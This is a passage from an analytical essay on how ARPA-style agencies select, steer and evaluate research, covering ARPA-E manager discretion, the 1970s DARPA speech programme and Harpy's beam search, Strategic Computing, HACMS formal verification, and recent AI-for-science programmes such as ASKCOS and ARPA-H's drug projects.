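ARPA-style agencies differ from grant-makers partly in how they select projects. ARPA-E is a good place to study this because it collects outside reviews but lets managers depart from them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, typically with three reviews each. Managers selected 31% of them. An extra point on the five-point review scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if managers had simply funded the highest-scoring proposals.

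Managers preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about. A proposal with scores of 2, 3 and 4 had a chance of selection about 14 percentage points higher than one with three 3s. This result became statistically insignificant when proposals with fewer than three reviews were excluded, but managers' preference for proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had given a low score, got stronger. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", but this could easily be luck, because "creative" was the only one of fifteen words tested that still predicted selection after adjusting for the average score.

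Goldstein and Kearney studied 165 finished ARPA-E projects worth $393m, comparing those with high review scores to those that managers had "promoted" from below the cut-off. They checked for papers, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. On average, the promoted projects did about as well as the high-scoring ones. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that managers' discretion let ARPA-E fund more uncertain and creative ideas without significantly worse short-term results.

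That conclusion is a bit generous. Promoted projects were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, but the margin of error runs from roughly 20 points worse to 25 points better. A real gap of 20 points would be very large, since only 42% of all the projects led to an application. In one version of the test, projects with at least one very poor review were 14 points less likely to produce one. The most useful comparison is also missing, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have produced. This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he is an investor at a venture firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

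Together, the results are mild evidence that one person with a budget will not choose badly, but they are not evidence that one person chooses better than a panel.

### How programme managers extend and cut

ARPA-E's managers can stop projects, but they seldom do. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 completed projects, about 6%, ended early. On average, managers added $0.2m to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. They rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter, and red means the team has missed a major go/no-go milestone and may not recover. About 39% of projects were red at least once, so most projects that missed a major milestone continued. A red project had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter.

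The gate in the staged example was much stricter, stopping three-quarters of the doomed projects. If it had stopped only 6 projects in every 100, all of them doomed, the cost per success would have been about £96m, compared with £55m with the stricter gate and £100m with none. If ARPA-E's projects were as likely to fail as those in the example, early termination alone would have saved it very little.

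Managers also have gentler options, such as changing milestones. They did this at least once in 45% of projects, and probably in more, since the agency's database didn't always record a changed target. If a team missed a milestone because it was too ambitious, the manager might lower the target or move the date, and if the team met it easily, the manager might raise the next one. In practice, ARPA-E seems more tolerant of early failure than a contract with strict gates, which is consistent with what Manso's model recommends. The committee thought that ARPA-E had some features of each approach.

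Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to examine whether these interventions made sense. They found that managers changed projects often, especially their schedules, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budget or schedule managers had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects of similar final size. For example, a project cut from $3m to $2m would tend to produce less than one planned at $2m. This could be because managers cut the weak projects, or because cuts partway through harmed projects that were doing fine by forcing layoffs. Separating the two explanations would take a trial in which some struggling projects, chosen at random, kept their money.

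The National Academies committee also checked one of the accountability worries, that managers leave before their projects finish. About 70% of projects changed manager at least once. After adjusting for a project's size, its length and the type of organisation running it, the committee found no relationship between a change of manager and whether the project ended early, finished green or finished red. This is reassuring, but the managers themselves award the colours, so a new manager who relaxed the milestones could make a project look healthier than it was.

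### Open topics and patient funding

The ARPA-E studies can't show whether tight targets help, because every project had milestones. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong come closer in a study of US Air Force research contracts for small firms. Under "conventional" topics the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, and under "open" topics firms proposed anything they thought it could use. They compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, so selection bias is much less of a worry than in the ARPA-E studies. Winning an open contract made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and further military business, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either.

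This counts against specifying the answer too closely, but an ARPA programme falls between open and tightly specified topics. Its manager usually sets a target, such as a battery cost, and lets the teams choose the method. The open topics attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, so part of the difference may come from who applied. The contracts also went to firms with something to sell, so they are weak evidence about academics building free software.

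Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity whose approach is the opposite of funding by milestones. It supports biomedical scientists for years at a time, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. The researchers compared it with NIH grants, which had shorter cycles and renewal terms less tolerant of failure. Howard Hughes investigators published highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records, and they were more likely to move into new subjects. Selection is again the main weakness, because the institute looks for people who are about to do something important, and the researchers could match scientists only on what they had already done.

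This study is still the best evidence that Manso's theory holds outside laboratory experiments, among working scientists over many years. It found that ordinary investigator grants did worse than the funding they were compared with, but it doesn't rank ARPA programmes against anything. The result suggests that some of what people dislike about grants is their short horizon, which a funder could fix without hiring programme managers.

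### Measuring a tool that nobody patents

None of these studies isolates AI tools. More than half of the companies in the start-up study were manufacturers, and ARPA-E's early awards were heavily concentrated in batteries. Results also varied greatly by subject, even within ARPA-E. By the time of the National Academies review, 60% of the projects in its programme on electric-vehicle batteries had produced a patent, while most of its programmes hadn't produced any. Because results differed so much between related kinds of hardware, an average taken mostly from hardware is a poor basis for predicting results in software.

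The outcome measures are a worse problem, because they would barely distinguish a very successful free tool from a mediocre one. If a team released a crystal predictor free of charge and a thousand laboratories used it, the tool would bring in neither patents nor investors. Publication counts would not measure its use either. Goldstein and Kearney found publications by searching for ARPA-E's award numbers, which would pick up the team's own papers but miss those by outside chemists, who have no reason to cite somebody else's award. The tool might register under one of their signs of commercial progress, a partnership with another government agency, if a public body took it over.

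ARPA-E's GRID DATA programme paid for open models and datasets of the electricity system, which researchers need to test new ways of running a grid. The National Academies committee thought such work might not be transformational itself but could help others develop technology that was. Counting patents and new companies would badly undervalue it, and would make an FRO that gave everything away look like a failure.

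In principle, an evaluator could use better measures, such as the number of laboratories still using a tool three years after its funding ended, the papers that cite it, or the experiments it saved. For the crystal predictor, the evaluator could survey chemists with and without it to estimate how many failed syntheses it prevented. This would take more work than searching a patent database, and the evaluator would have to start before the programme closed, while the team still knew who its users were.

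Comparisons are also difficult because large successes can take decades to appear. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" for agencies that seek transformational technology. That seems too pessimistic for a tool with a known set of users, whose value can be shown within a few years. It is more reasonable for the rare large successes on which the reputations of ARPA-style agencies depend. The National Academies give the example of magnetic tape, which took more than 40 years to store more information per dollar than printed paper, while the studies of ARPA-E's papers and patents covered about six years.

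## Historical cases of AI funded against fixed targets

Two DARPA programmes required AI researchers to meet targets by set dates. Speech Understanding Research ran from 1971 to 1976, and one of its systems met the targets on time. Strategic Computing, which began in 1983, fell well short of its most ambitious goals. Researchers kept working on both sets of problems for decades, so the work that the targets encouraged can be compared with the work that later proved important.

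### The speech targets

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended that DARPA spend five years on programs that understand connected speech, meaning whole sentences spoken without a pause after each word. Almost nobody had built such a program. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, an account by the head of Carnegie Mellon's speech group, stresses that the study group set specific performance goals instead of vague objectives. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list them. By 1976, a system should:

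- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American, in a quiet room with a good microphone
- need only slight tuning for each speaker
- handle 1,000 words, with "a highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task
- misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences
- use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech

The group gave this "a moderate chance of success". A semantic error was a misunderstanding that would have made the program answer a different question from the one the speaker asked. Mishearing a word didn't count if the answer was the same.

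The targets set no minimum for how varied the sentences had to be. Some of the people who later built the systems, including Reddy and William Woods of the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), sat on the study group, so they helped set the targets for their own work. DARPA could hardly have avoided this, since few other people knew enough to set them.

### How Harpy worked

The programme had five main contractors and four specialist ones, according to *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977), the proceedings of a conference held a year after the programme ended. Carnegie Mellon alone built several systems. Reddy estimated that a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which gives between a million and a hundred million possible designs. His group therefore built systems it expected to throw away,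 to learn which decisions mattered.

One of these, Dragon, stored all its information about the language in a single network and searched every path through it. It made fewer mistakes than the group's earlier Hearsay-I but ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student, compared the two systems' design choices and used the results to build Harpy. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes a network like Dragon's with a search that follows only the most promising paths.

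Harpy's task was to search a collection of documents by voice, and its designers wrote a grammar that fixed every sentence a user could say. The system did most of its processing before anyone spoke to it. A compiler program turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a small network of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For 1,011 words this took 13 hours of computer time and produced a network of 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound. Every path from start to end was one way of pronouncing one allowed sentence.

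Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar. It allows "please help me", "please help us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something", so there are six sentences in all. When someone speaks, Harpy divides the sound into short segments and works from left to right. The score of the best path that reaches node *j* at segment *i* is:

S(i, j) = m(i, j) + max S(i − 1, k)

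Here m(i, j) measures how well segment *i* matches node *j*, and the maximum covers every node *k* that leads to *j*. After each segment, Harpy drops any path whose score is too far below the best one. If the limit is 25 points, and "please show" has 310 points and "please help" has 300, Harpy keeps both. If the next segment takes them to 345 and 315, it drops "please help".

This method, known as beam search, keeps many paths where the sound is ambiguous and few where it is clear. Harpy typically checked only about 3% of its nodes, or roughly 450. It could only return sentences in its grammar, so a user of the tiny version who said "please sell me everything" would probably get "please show me everything", the closest sentence it had.

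### The scores

Erman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the four systems that teams tested at the end of the programme:

| System | Test | Average number of words that could come next | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Many" speakers | None set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
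| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy made half as many errors as the targets allowed and used about a tenth of the permitted computing. It met the target of "many" speakers only loosely, with five, and each had to record about 20 training sentences. But the test took place in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the targets required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

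The teams attempted different languages, so the table doesn't show that Carnegie Mellon had the best speech researchers. BBN's system answered questions about travel plans, and its grammar allowed an average of 196 possible next words after each word, against 33 for Harpy, but the targets gave BBN no credit for this difference. If those averages held at every step, a seven-word sentence would have about 260,000 times as many possibilities in BBN's language as in Harpy's.

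Hearsay-II gives a cleaner comparison because its researchers tested it with two grammars and the same vocabulary. Loosening the grammar to allow 46 possible next words instead of 33 raised its error rate from 9% to 26%. The 9% is only two mistakes in 22 sentences, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but Reddy reports a rise from 16% to 26% on about 100 sentences. Narrowing the task slightly could therefore decide whether a team passed.

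Hearsay-II also shows the risk of early go/no-go decisions. In January 1976 its first complete version got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words, and any reasonable accuracy test that month would have stopped the project. By September the team had redesigned the system, and it came close to the targets with four times the vocabulary.

### Why the funding ended

DARPA ended the programme in 1976, as planned, and did not renew it. Breaux and colleagues' proceedings describe overall government and industry spending on voice technology as rising, but shifting from basic research to engineering. DARPA's reason for not renewing the programme is uncertain. It had asked for a demonstration and got one, so it may have considered the job done. It also had good grounds to doubt that five more years of Harpy would produce a system that ordinary people could talk to.

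Harpy's compiled network grew very large as the language became more complex, and Erman and colleagues expected that new kinds of knowledge would be hard to fit into it. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words. He thought better use of disk storage would solve this, and his group already had a version that kept the network on disk and ran about as well on a small computer.

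Harpy also made more errors with new speakers. On a task that involved only spoken digits, it got 2% of words wrong. The error rate rose to 7% when the researchers used one set of sound templates for 20 speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

Eleven years after Harpy, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx, which Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, describes as the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately from any speaker with a large vocabulary. Sphinx learned statistics about speech from recordings. Dragon had also used probabilities, for the transitions between steps in its network, but Lowerre left them out of Harpy, so the system that won in 1976 lacked a component that later proved important. The narrow project still produced a general method, because Harpy's beam search became a standard technique in speech recognition and machine translation.

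Hearsay-II was less accurate and slower than Harpy, but it was also influential. Its modules shared their guesses through a common store called a blackboard, and other researchers reused this design for planning, image analysis and interpreting protein crystallography data. DARPA's targets gave teams no credit for designs that others could reuse.

Harpy was an excellent result if DARPA wanted a voice interface for one document collection, and the artificial grammar was a sensible way to get it. But if DARPA wanted a method that would grow into general speech understanding, the grammar let a team meet the targets without solving much of the problem. A funder of scientific AI has the same choice. For a predictor that only has to handle one class of battery crystals, narrowing the task is harmless and probably helpful. A funder that hopes to extend the predictor to other materials should test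 for that, for example by scoring teams on a class of crystals they haven't seen.

### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing was far larger. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort that covered computer design, gallium arsenide chips and military systems. The article reviews the main history of the programme, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned.

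Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme. According to Roland and Shiman, he saw it as a source of patronage for his "professional family" of computer researchers. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed a programme that the armed services would also support, and assigned Clinton Kelly to outline applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* explains that the three applications combined what Kahn's research seemed likely to make possible with what would interest the military.

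DARPA planned for the applications to drive the research. A self-driving Army vehicle would need better computer vision, which would need faster computers, which would need better chips. DARPA could then work backwards from the vehicle to decide what each laboratory had to deliver and when. This approach is close to the mission-driven research that Azoulay and colleagues recommend.

| Application | Intended user | Purpose | Result |
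|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Drive without a crew | Followed roads slowly in demonstrations; the Army never adopted it |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Advise a fighter pilot in flight | Ran in simulators, not in combat aircraft |
| Battle management | Navy | Help commanders plan fleet operations | The Pacific Fleet used some of the planning software |

*ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the results mixed and suggests that the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals. The battle management work probably did best because it depended least on unfinished technology. Software that helps staff officers compare ships' schedules can run on an ordinary computer, and a person can correct its mistakes, whereas a self-driving vehicle has to interpret camera images in time to steer.

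The schedule was fragile because many parts had to be ready together. Suppose the vehicle needed new vision software, a faster computer, better chips, planning software and a team to combine them, and each had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance of all five being ready on time would be 33%. Each laboratory could reasonably think its own deadline realistic even though the programme was likely to be late. Slow computers made this worse, and good management could not have fixed them by 1987.

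The contractor building the vehicle had to give its demonstration even when a part was late. Roland and Shiman call one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A team that has to show a vehicle driving on a known road in a known month has a strong reason to use components it already has and tune them to that road. The vehicle then passes, but the tuning is of little use on another road and takes months that could have gone into improving the vehicle's vision.

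Narrowing the task worked less well here than it did for Harpy. The speech targets explicitly permitted an artificial language, and nobody had to use the resulting system. The Army couldn't choose an artificial battlefield, so a vehicle built for a narrower task could meet its scheduled targets but still not do what the Army needed.

Fixed targets weren't the only cause, because DARPA later had more success with another fixed target in driving. No vehicle finished the desert course in its 2004 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, but five finished a similar race in 2005, and the races led to the first modern self-driving cars. By then computers and sensors were much better, and DARPA set the course without prescribing the technology. For scientific AI, this suggests setting targets more cautiously for a system that runs a whole laboratory than for a crystal predictor. The laboratory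 system depends on robots, planning software and models all working, while a team can train the predictor on existing data.

### HSARPA

Strategic Computing and the speech programme at least came from an agency with the authority that the ARPA model calls for. For the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), the US government copied the name and some of the structure. Congress authorised HSARPA in 2002 as a DARPA-like body within the new Department of Homeland Security, according to Bonvillian in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*.

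In Government Executive's *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision* (2004), HSARPA's director, David Bolka, called the agency's name "a little bit of an unfortunate title" because it made everybody think of DARPA. He said only about 10% of his agency's work was comparable to DARPA's.

The law that created HSARPA helps to explain this. It made the department's Directorate for Science and Technology, which included HSARPA, responsible for setting research priorities. It also made HSARPA responsible for developing, testing and deploying critical technologies and speeding up prototypes, as well as supporting research that might bring revolutionary change. A new department with airports and borders to protect was likely to want equipment soon. DARPA also belongs to a larger department, but its managers design their own programmes and choose the problems.

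HSARPA is therefore poor evidence about whether the ARPA model works for homeland security, because the department mostly didn't try it. Supporters of the model could excuse any failure by saying that the agency wasn't a real ARPA, but the argument is more convincing here because Bolka made it in the agency's early days, before anyone could judge its results. Anyone using a new agency's record as evidence should check who designs its programmes and who can redirect its budget, because the name doesn't show either.

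### What historical cases can show

Remembered programmes are not a random sample of all programmes, and studying them in more detail doesn't correct this. Suppose an agency runs 100 programmes, of which 5 are great successes, 15 are clear failures and 80 are ordinary. If historians write about 4 of the successes, 2 of the failures and 1 of the ordinary ones, then 4 of the 7 recorded cases (57%) are great successes, when the true rate is 5%.

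Failures also leave fewer records. The Learning Agency, a US education consultancy, reports that ARPA programmes often repeat earlier mistakes because little is recorded about how previous ones failed. The speech programme is unusually well documented, partly because its teams were proud of it. Reddy and most of Erman's co-authors were describing systems they had built, and DARPA paid for the history of Strategic Computing. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, and Erman and colleagues acknowledge that a rival system beat theirs, but their explanations warrant more caution than their test scores.

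How successful a programme seems also depends on when it is judged. A reviewer in 1977 could have called Harpy a triumph or a dead end. By 1987, with Sphinx working, the same reviewer might have seen the programme as useful training for a group that later succeeded with a different approach. The driverless vehicle looked like a failure for more than a decade, but now looks more like an early attempt at something that was possible.

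Historical cases can show how something happened. The written speech targets, grammars and scores all survive, so readers can trace how the wording about artificial syntax made Harpy's design a good way to meet them. A case can also disprove a sweeping claim. Speech Understanding Research shows that researchers in a field with almost no experience can set numerical targets five years ahead and meet them, though not how often they would.

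Neither programme had a comparison group, such as similar speech researchers who received the same money as ordinary grants and whose results were compared ten years later. The nearest comparison is IBM, which paid for its own speech research in the 1970s. According to Erman and colleagues, IBM's goals left little room for relying on a restricted grammar and task. Its researchers developed statistical methods that later became standard in the field. This favours patient funding with a broader goal, but IBM also differed from DARPA's contractors in its staff, computers and commercial reasons for wanting the technology, so one can't attribute the difference in results to how it set its targets.

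## Records of AI-for-science programmes at DARPA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H

More recent programmes are harder to judge than the 1976 speech tests because agencies announce aims and budgets more readily than they compare results with targets. Some researchers they funded have published peer-reviewed results, which deserve more weight than an agency's account of its own success. This section covers five programmes at DARPA, one at ARPA-E and two at ARPA-H, with aims ranging from protecting a helicopter against hackers to predicting which drugs are toxic.

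### HACMS

DARPA began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012, and teams demonstrated the results on a quadcopter and a helicopter in 2017, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). HACMS focused on formal verification rather than machine learning. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification. Some scientific AI now also aims to produce proofs that another program can check.

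Suppose a drone's radio has room in memory for a 256-byte message. If an attacker sends 300 bytes and the software doesn't check the length, the extra 44 bytes overwrite the adjacent memory, which might hold instructions for the drone. A tester can try thousands of messages without finding one that causes this. A proof can show that the software checks the length of every possible message before copying it. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, so it gives no protection against kinds of attack that the specification leaves out.

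In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher, who managed the programme at the start, explains how it divided the work. Researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter they could all use. Boeing engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing staff could work on.

DARPA's *HACMS* describes how a "red team" of professional hackers attacked both vehicles, a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. At the start, the hackers could take over the systems remotely. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its mission computer into partitions, so that someone who broke into one couldn't reach the rest. The hackers then failed to get in. Boeing's engineers thought their helicopter was already safe, but the red team easily reached its flight-control computer. After the researchers did the same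 to the helicopter's software, the red team attacked it for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the hackers access to the partition that ran the camera, and they couldn't get out of it. They failed again while two test pilots were flying the helicopter, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

This was a demanding test, because the people judging the software were trying to break it and had succeeded before the changes. But the researchers introduced the proofs and the partitions together, so the test can't show how much of the protection came from each. Testing a vehicle with partitions but no proofs would have helped to separate their effects. DARPA also funded both the researchers and the people trying to break the software.

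Some claims about HACMS go further than the evidence. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, whose team built some of the software, told reporters that the team had proofs that its systems had no exploitable vulnerabilities. A proof can't rule out attacks that its specification doesn't describe. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* reports that the hackers had "months" of full access, while DARPA's account of the helicopter test gives six weeks. The Army may be counting the whole programme.

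DARPA reports that the tools are public and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them. In August 2021 it took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking conference, where nobody broke in, according to Gernot (2021). His team had helped supply seL4, the verified program at the core of the drone's operating system. In a later DARPA test, the Army used formal methods to protect an off-road vehicle. Broader adoption seems slow. Years after the helicopter flights, Aviation Week reported that DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, was still urging aviation maintenance companies and the wider defence industry to take up the methods. Rewriting software that already works is expensive, and customers can't easily see the benefit.

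### Make-It and how a synthesis planner works

DARPA originally described the goal of its Make-It programme as a fully automated chemical synthesiser that could make, purify and analyse a wide range of small molecules and scale up their production. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on its part from February 2016 to February 2021, according to its final report, *Automated System for Knowledge-based Continuous Organic Synthesis (ASKCOS)* (2021). ASKCOS is also the name of MIT's software for planning how to make a molecule.

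The planner starts with the target and works backwards until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy, as *ASKCOS* (2024) explains. Chemists call this retrosynthesis. Paracetamol is a convenient example, because a simple route takes only two reactions:

1. The chemist enters the structure of paracetamol. The planner also has a list of chemicals for sale.
2. A neural network trained on recorded reactions ranks ways of taking the molecule apart. Many planners use templates, which are rules that match a pattern in a product to the ingredients that could form it. One template breaks the bond next to the nitrogen atom, which gives 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride.
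3. The planner looks up both chemicals. Suppose acetic anhydride is on the list but 4-aminophenol isn't.
4. It repeats the second step for 4-aminophenol, and finds that a laboratory could make it by adding hydrogen to 4-nitrophenol. That chemical is on the list, so the route is complete.
5. Other models check the route in the forward direction. One predicts what the ingredients would really produce, in case they would react in some other way, and another suggests a solvent, a temperature and other conditions.

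Larger molecules are difficult because the number of routes grows so quickly. If the network suggests 50 ways to take apart each molecule, a search six steps deep has 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, sequences to consider. The planner therefore has to choose which branches to explore. A common rule gives each branch this score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier searches down that branch, P is the network's initial estimate of how promising it is, N is the number of searches from the current molecule, n is the number down that branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours less-explored branches. Suppose c is 1 and the planner has searched 9 times from one molecule, always down branch A, with an average result of 0.5. If P is 0.6 for A, its score is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.68. Branch B has a P of only 0.3, but the planner has never tried it, so its score is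 0.3 × 3/1 = 0.9 and the planner tries it next.

The models that guide the search limit how good it can be. As with crystals, chemists rarely publish their failures, so a network trained on the literature learns from few examples of plausible reactions that don't work.

The best evidence from Make-It is a peer-reviewed study in which the MIT group connected its planner to a robot that assembled equipment for each reaction and pumped the chemicals through it. The system made fifteen drugs and drug-like molecules, including five ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure, and four anti-inflammatory drugs. Similar molecules could share routes and equipment, so the fifteen needed only eight planned routes and nine arrangements of equipment. People still had to add details to the routes and develop the processes, so the system was far from being able to make any requested molecule on its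 own. In a double-blind test of a different planner, chemists showed no preference between its routes and routes from the literature. That test measured whether the routes looked sensible, which is easier to achieve than routes that work in practice.

The software, ASKCOS, lasted better than the machine. In May 2018, almost three years before DARPA's funding of the MIT project ended, MIT began working with 13 pharmaceutical and chemical companies on machine learning for drug synthesis. DARPA reports that the companies contributed their own data. By August 2024, three and a half years after the project ended, ASKCOS was an open-source web application and its developers were still presenting it at conferences, although this doesn't show how many chemists use it.

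Make-It had two advantages that other scientific tools may lack. First, drug companies had an obvious use for the planner, and several firms were already selling proprietary planners, so there were customers willing to pay for such software. A planner for a subject with no related industry would be harder to hand over. Second, MIT found its partners midway through the project, when it could still adapt the tool to their needs.

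### Programmes that aimed to speed up discovery

DARPA announced Synergistic Discovery and Design (SD2) in November 2016 and asked for proposals by February 2017 (DARPA, *Synergistic Discovery and Design*, 2016). Aircraft designers can simulate a wing before they build it, but nobody has an equally good simulation of a living cell or a new polymer. SD2 proposed methods that would learn from experimental data to design things without such simulations.

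SD2's stated aim includes no number, so it's hard to say whether the programme reached it. In May 2022, more than five years after proposals were due, *SD2* (2022), a synopsis by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still described the problem that SD2 "will address". A better target would have been a limit on the number of experiments needed to reach a chosen design. For example, if polymer chemists usually need 60 experiments to find a material of a given stiffness, the programme could have required a team to do it in 20, with a second group of chemists working in the usual way for comparison.

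Accelerated Molecular Discovery (AMD) continued the chemistry from Make-It. DARPA (2018) quotes AMD's programme manager, Anne Fischer, who had also spoken for Make-It, as wanting to cut the time to design, validate and optimise a new molecule from several years to a few months or even weeks. The funding call, DARPA's *Accelerated Molecular Discovery (AMD)* (2018), set a January 2019 deadline for proposals. DARPA describes a planned loop in which software would extract data from databases and papers, models would predict which molecules to try, automated equipment would make and measure them, and the measurements would improve the models.

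How hard the years-to-months target is to meet depends heavily on the molecule. A chemist who wants a slightly redder dye might finish in months without any AI, while a new battery electrolyte could take a decade. MIT researchers later published peer-reviewed work in which an automated system designed, made and tested dyes in repeated rounds. Dyes are a sensible choice because a machine can measure their colour quickly. The work shows that the loop can run in at least one area of chemistry, but not that the programme as a whole cut years to months.

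### DIFFERENTIATE and how a surrogate works

ARPA-E launched DIFFERENTIATE in April 2019, offering up to $20m to bring machine learning into the design of energy technology, according to the Department of Energy (2019). In November it awarded $15m to 23 projects, or about $650,000 each, roughly a quarter of the average ARPA-E award. HPCwire (2019) describes a two-year effort that included work on solar panels, wind turbines and aircraft engine compressors.

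Many such projects need a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulation. DARPA argues for faster methods in its Symbiotic Design programme, which concerned drones and other software-controlled machines. It says that accurate models of these machines take too long and cost too much, while cheaper ones leave a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer is designing the hull of an underwater drone and wants as little drag as possible. A hull has a length, a diameter and a few numbers that describe the nose and tail. An accurate simulation of water flowing around one hull takes 10 hours, so testing 5,000 hulls would take 50,000 hours of computing. With a surrogate, she would go through these steps:

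1. She simulates 200 varied hulls accurately, which takes 2,000 hours.
2. She trains a neural network on most of the results, so that it predicts drag from the shape. She uses the rest to measure its errors.
3. An optimisation program proposes hulls, gets a predicted drag for each one from the network, and uses the answers to propose better hulls. If the network is 100 times as fast as the simulation, 5,000 hulls take 500 hours.
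4. She simulates the 20 best hulls accurately, which takes another 200 hours. If the predictions were wrong, she adds these results to the training data and repeats the last two steps.

The whole process takes 2,700 hours if one round is enough, which is about 18 times as fast as simulating everything. The network itself is 100 times as fast as simulation, but the engineer still has to run the simulations that train and check it. If she needed to compare only 150 hulls, the surrogate would not save any time.

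The fourth step matters because an optimiser tends to select designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 10,000 hulls all have a true drag of 100 units, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2. The hull with the lowest prediction will appear to have a drag of about 92, though it is no better than the others. A typical error of 2% is therefore enough to mislead an engineer who picks the best of thousands of similar designs.

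Some loops also estimate how uncertain each prediction is and use this to help choose what to simulate next, a method known as Bayesian optimisation. If the surrogate predicts a drag of 90 ± 1 for one hull and 92 ± 3 for another, the engineer may want to simulate the second because its drag could turn out lower. Its drag would be 86 at two margins of error below the prediction, compared with 88 for the first.

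*DARPA SDCPS*, a page by a researcher on the Symbiotic Design programme, reports a surrogate that was 100 times as fast as the simulation, with an average error of 1.85%. These are the researcher's own figures, and the speed-up probably leaves out training time, as such figures often do.

It is not established what the 23 DIFFERENTIATE projects achieved, and they began after the period that the statistical studies of ARPA-E cover. David Tew, who directed the programme, said its purpose was to find out whether such tools were worth paying for, according to Federal News Network's *Using machine learning to 'automate' employee expertise*. That is a sensible question for a small programme, and a clear "no" would have been a useful answer. ExecutiveGov reported that Tew hoped the projects would lead to open-source software, commercial software and private algorithms inside large companies. An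 outside evaluator would struggle to find the private algorithms, so the programme could have been more successful than its public results suggest.

### ARPA-H's two drug programmes

ARPA-H's CATALYST programme, launched in 2024, funds software that predicts whether a drug candidate will be toxic to people, so that companies can drop dangerous candidates before clinical trials. Researchers traditionally rely on animal tests, which are an imperfect guide to toxicity in people.

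The accuracy target for such a tool needs to account for false alarms, because a milestone that counted only the toxic drugs caught would reward a team for flagging nearly everything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates would damage the liver, and the software flags 80 of them along with 180 (20%) of the 900 safe candidates. Only 80 of the 260 flagged candidates, or 31%, would be toxic, and a company that dropped all 260 would lose 180 safe drugs.

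In February 2024, ARPA-H announced MATRIX, a three-year contract of more than $48m with Every Cure, a US nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs. The project's software scores how likely each drug is to treat each disease. With 3,000 drugs and 10,000 diseases, for instance, there would be 30 million pairs to rank, too many for doctors to consider one by one.

Drug repurposing illustrates the public-goods argument. Once a drug's patent has expired, any manufacturer can sell it, so a company that paid for a trial of a new use would share the profits with its competitors. A nonprofit doesn't need to make that money back. However, ranking drug-disease pairs costs little compared with testing them. Even the top 0.01% of 30 million pairs would be 3,000 candidates, each needing evidence from patients.

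It is not established whether CATALYST's or MATRIX's tools do better than existing methods. In a fair test, the teams would record their predictions and then wait for trial results, but three years is short for that. They could get an earlier answer by training on data up to some past year and predicting which drugs succeeded afterwards, if no later results had leaked into the training data.

### expMath

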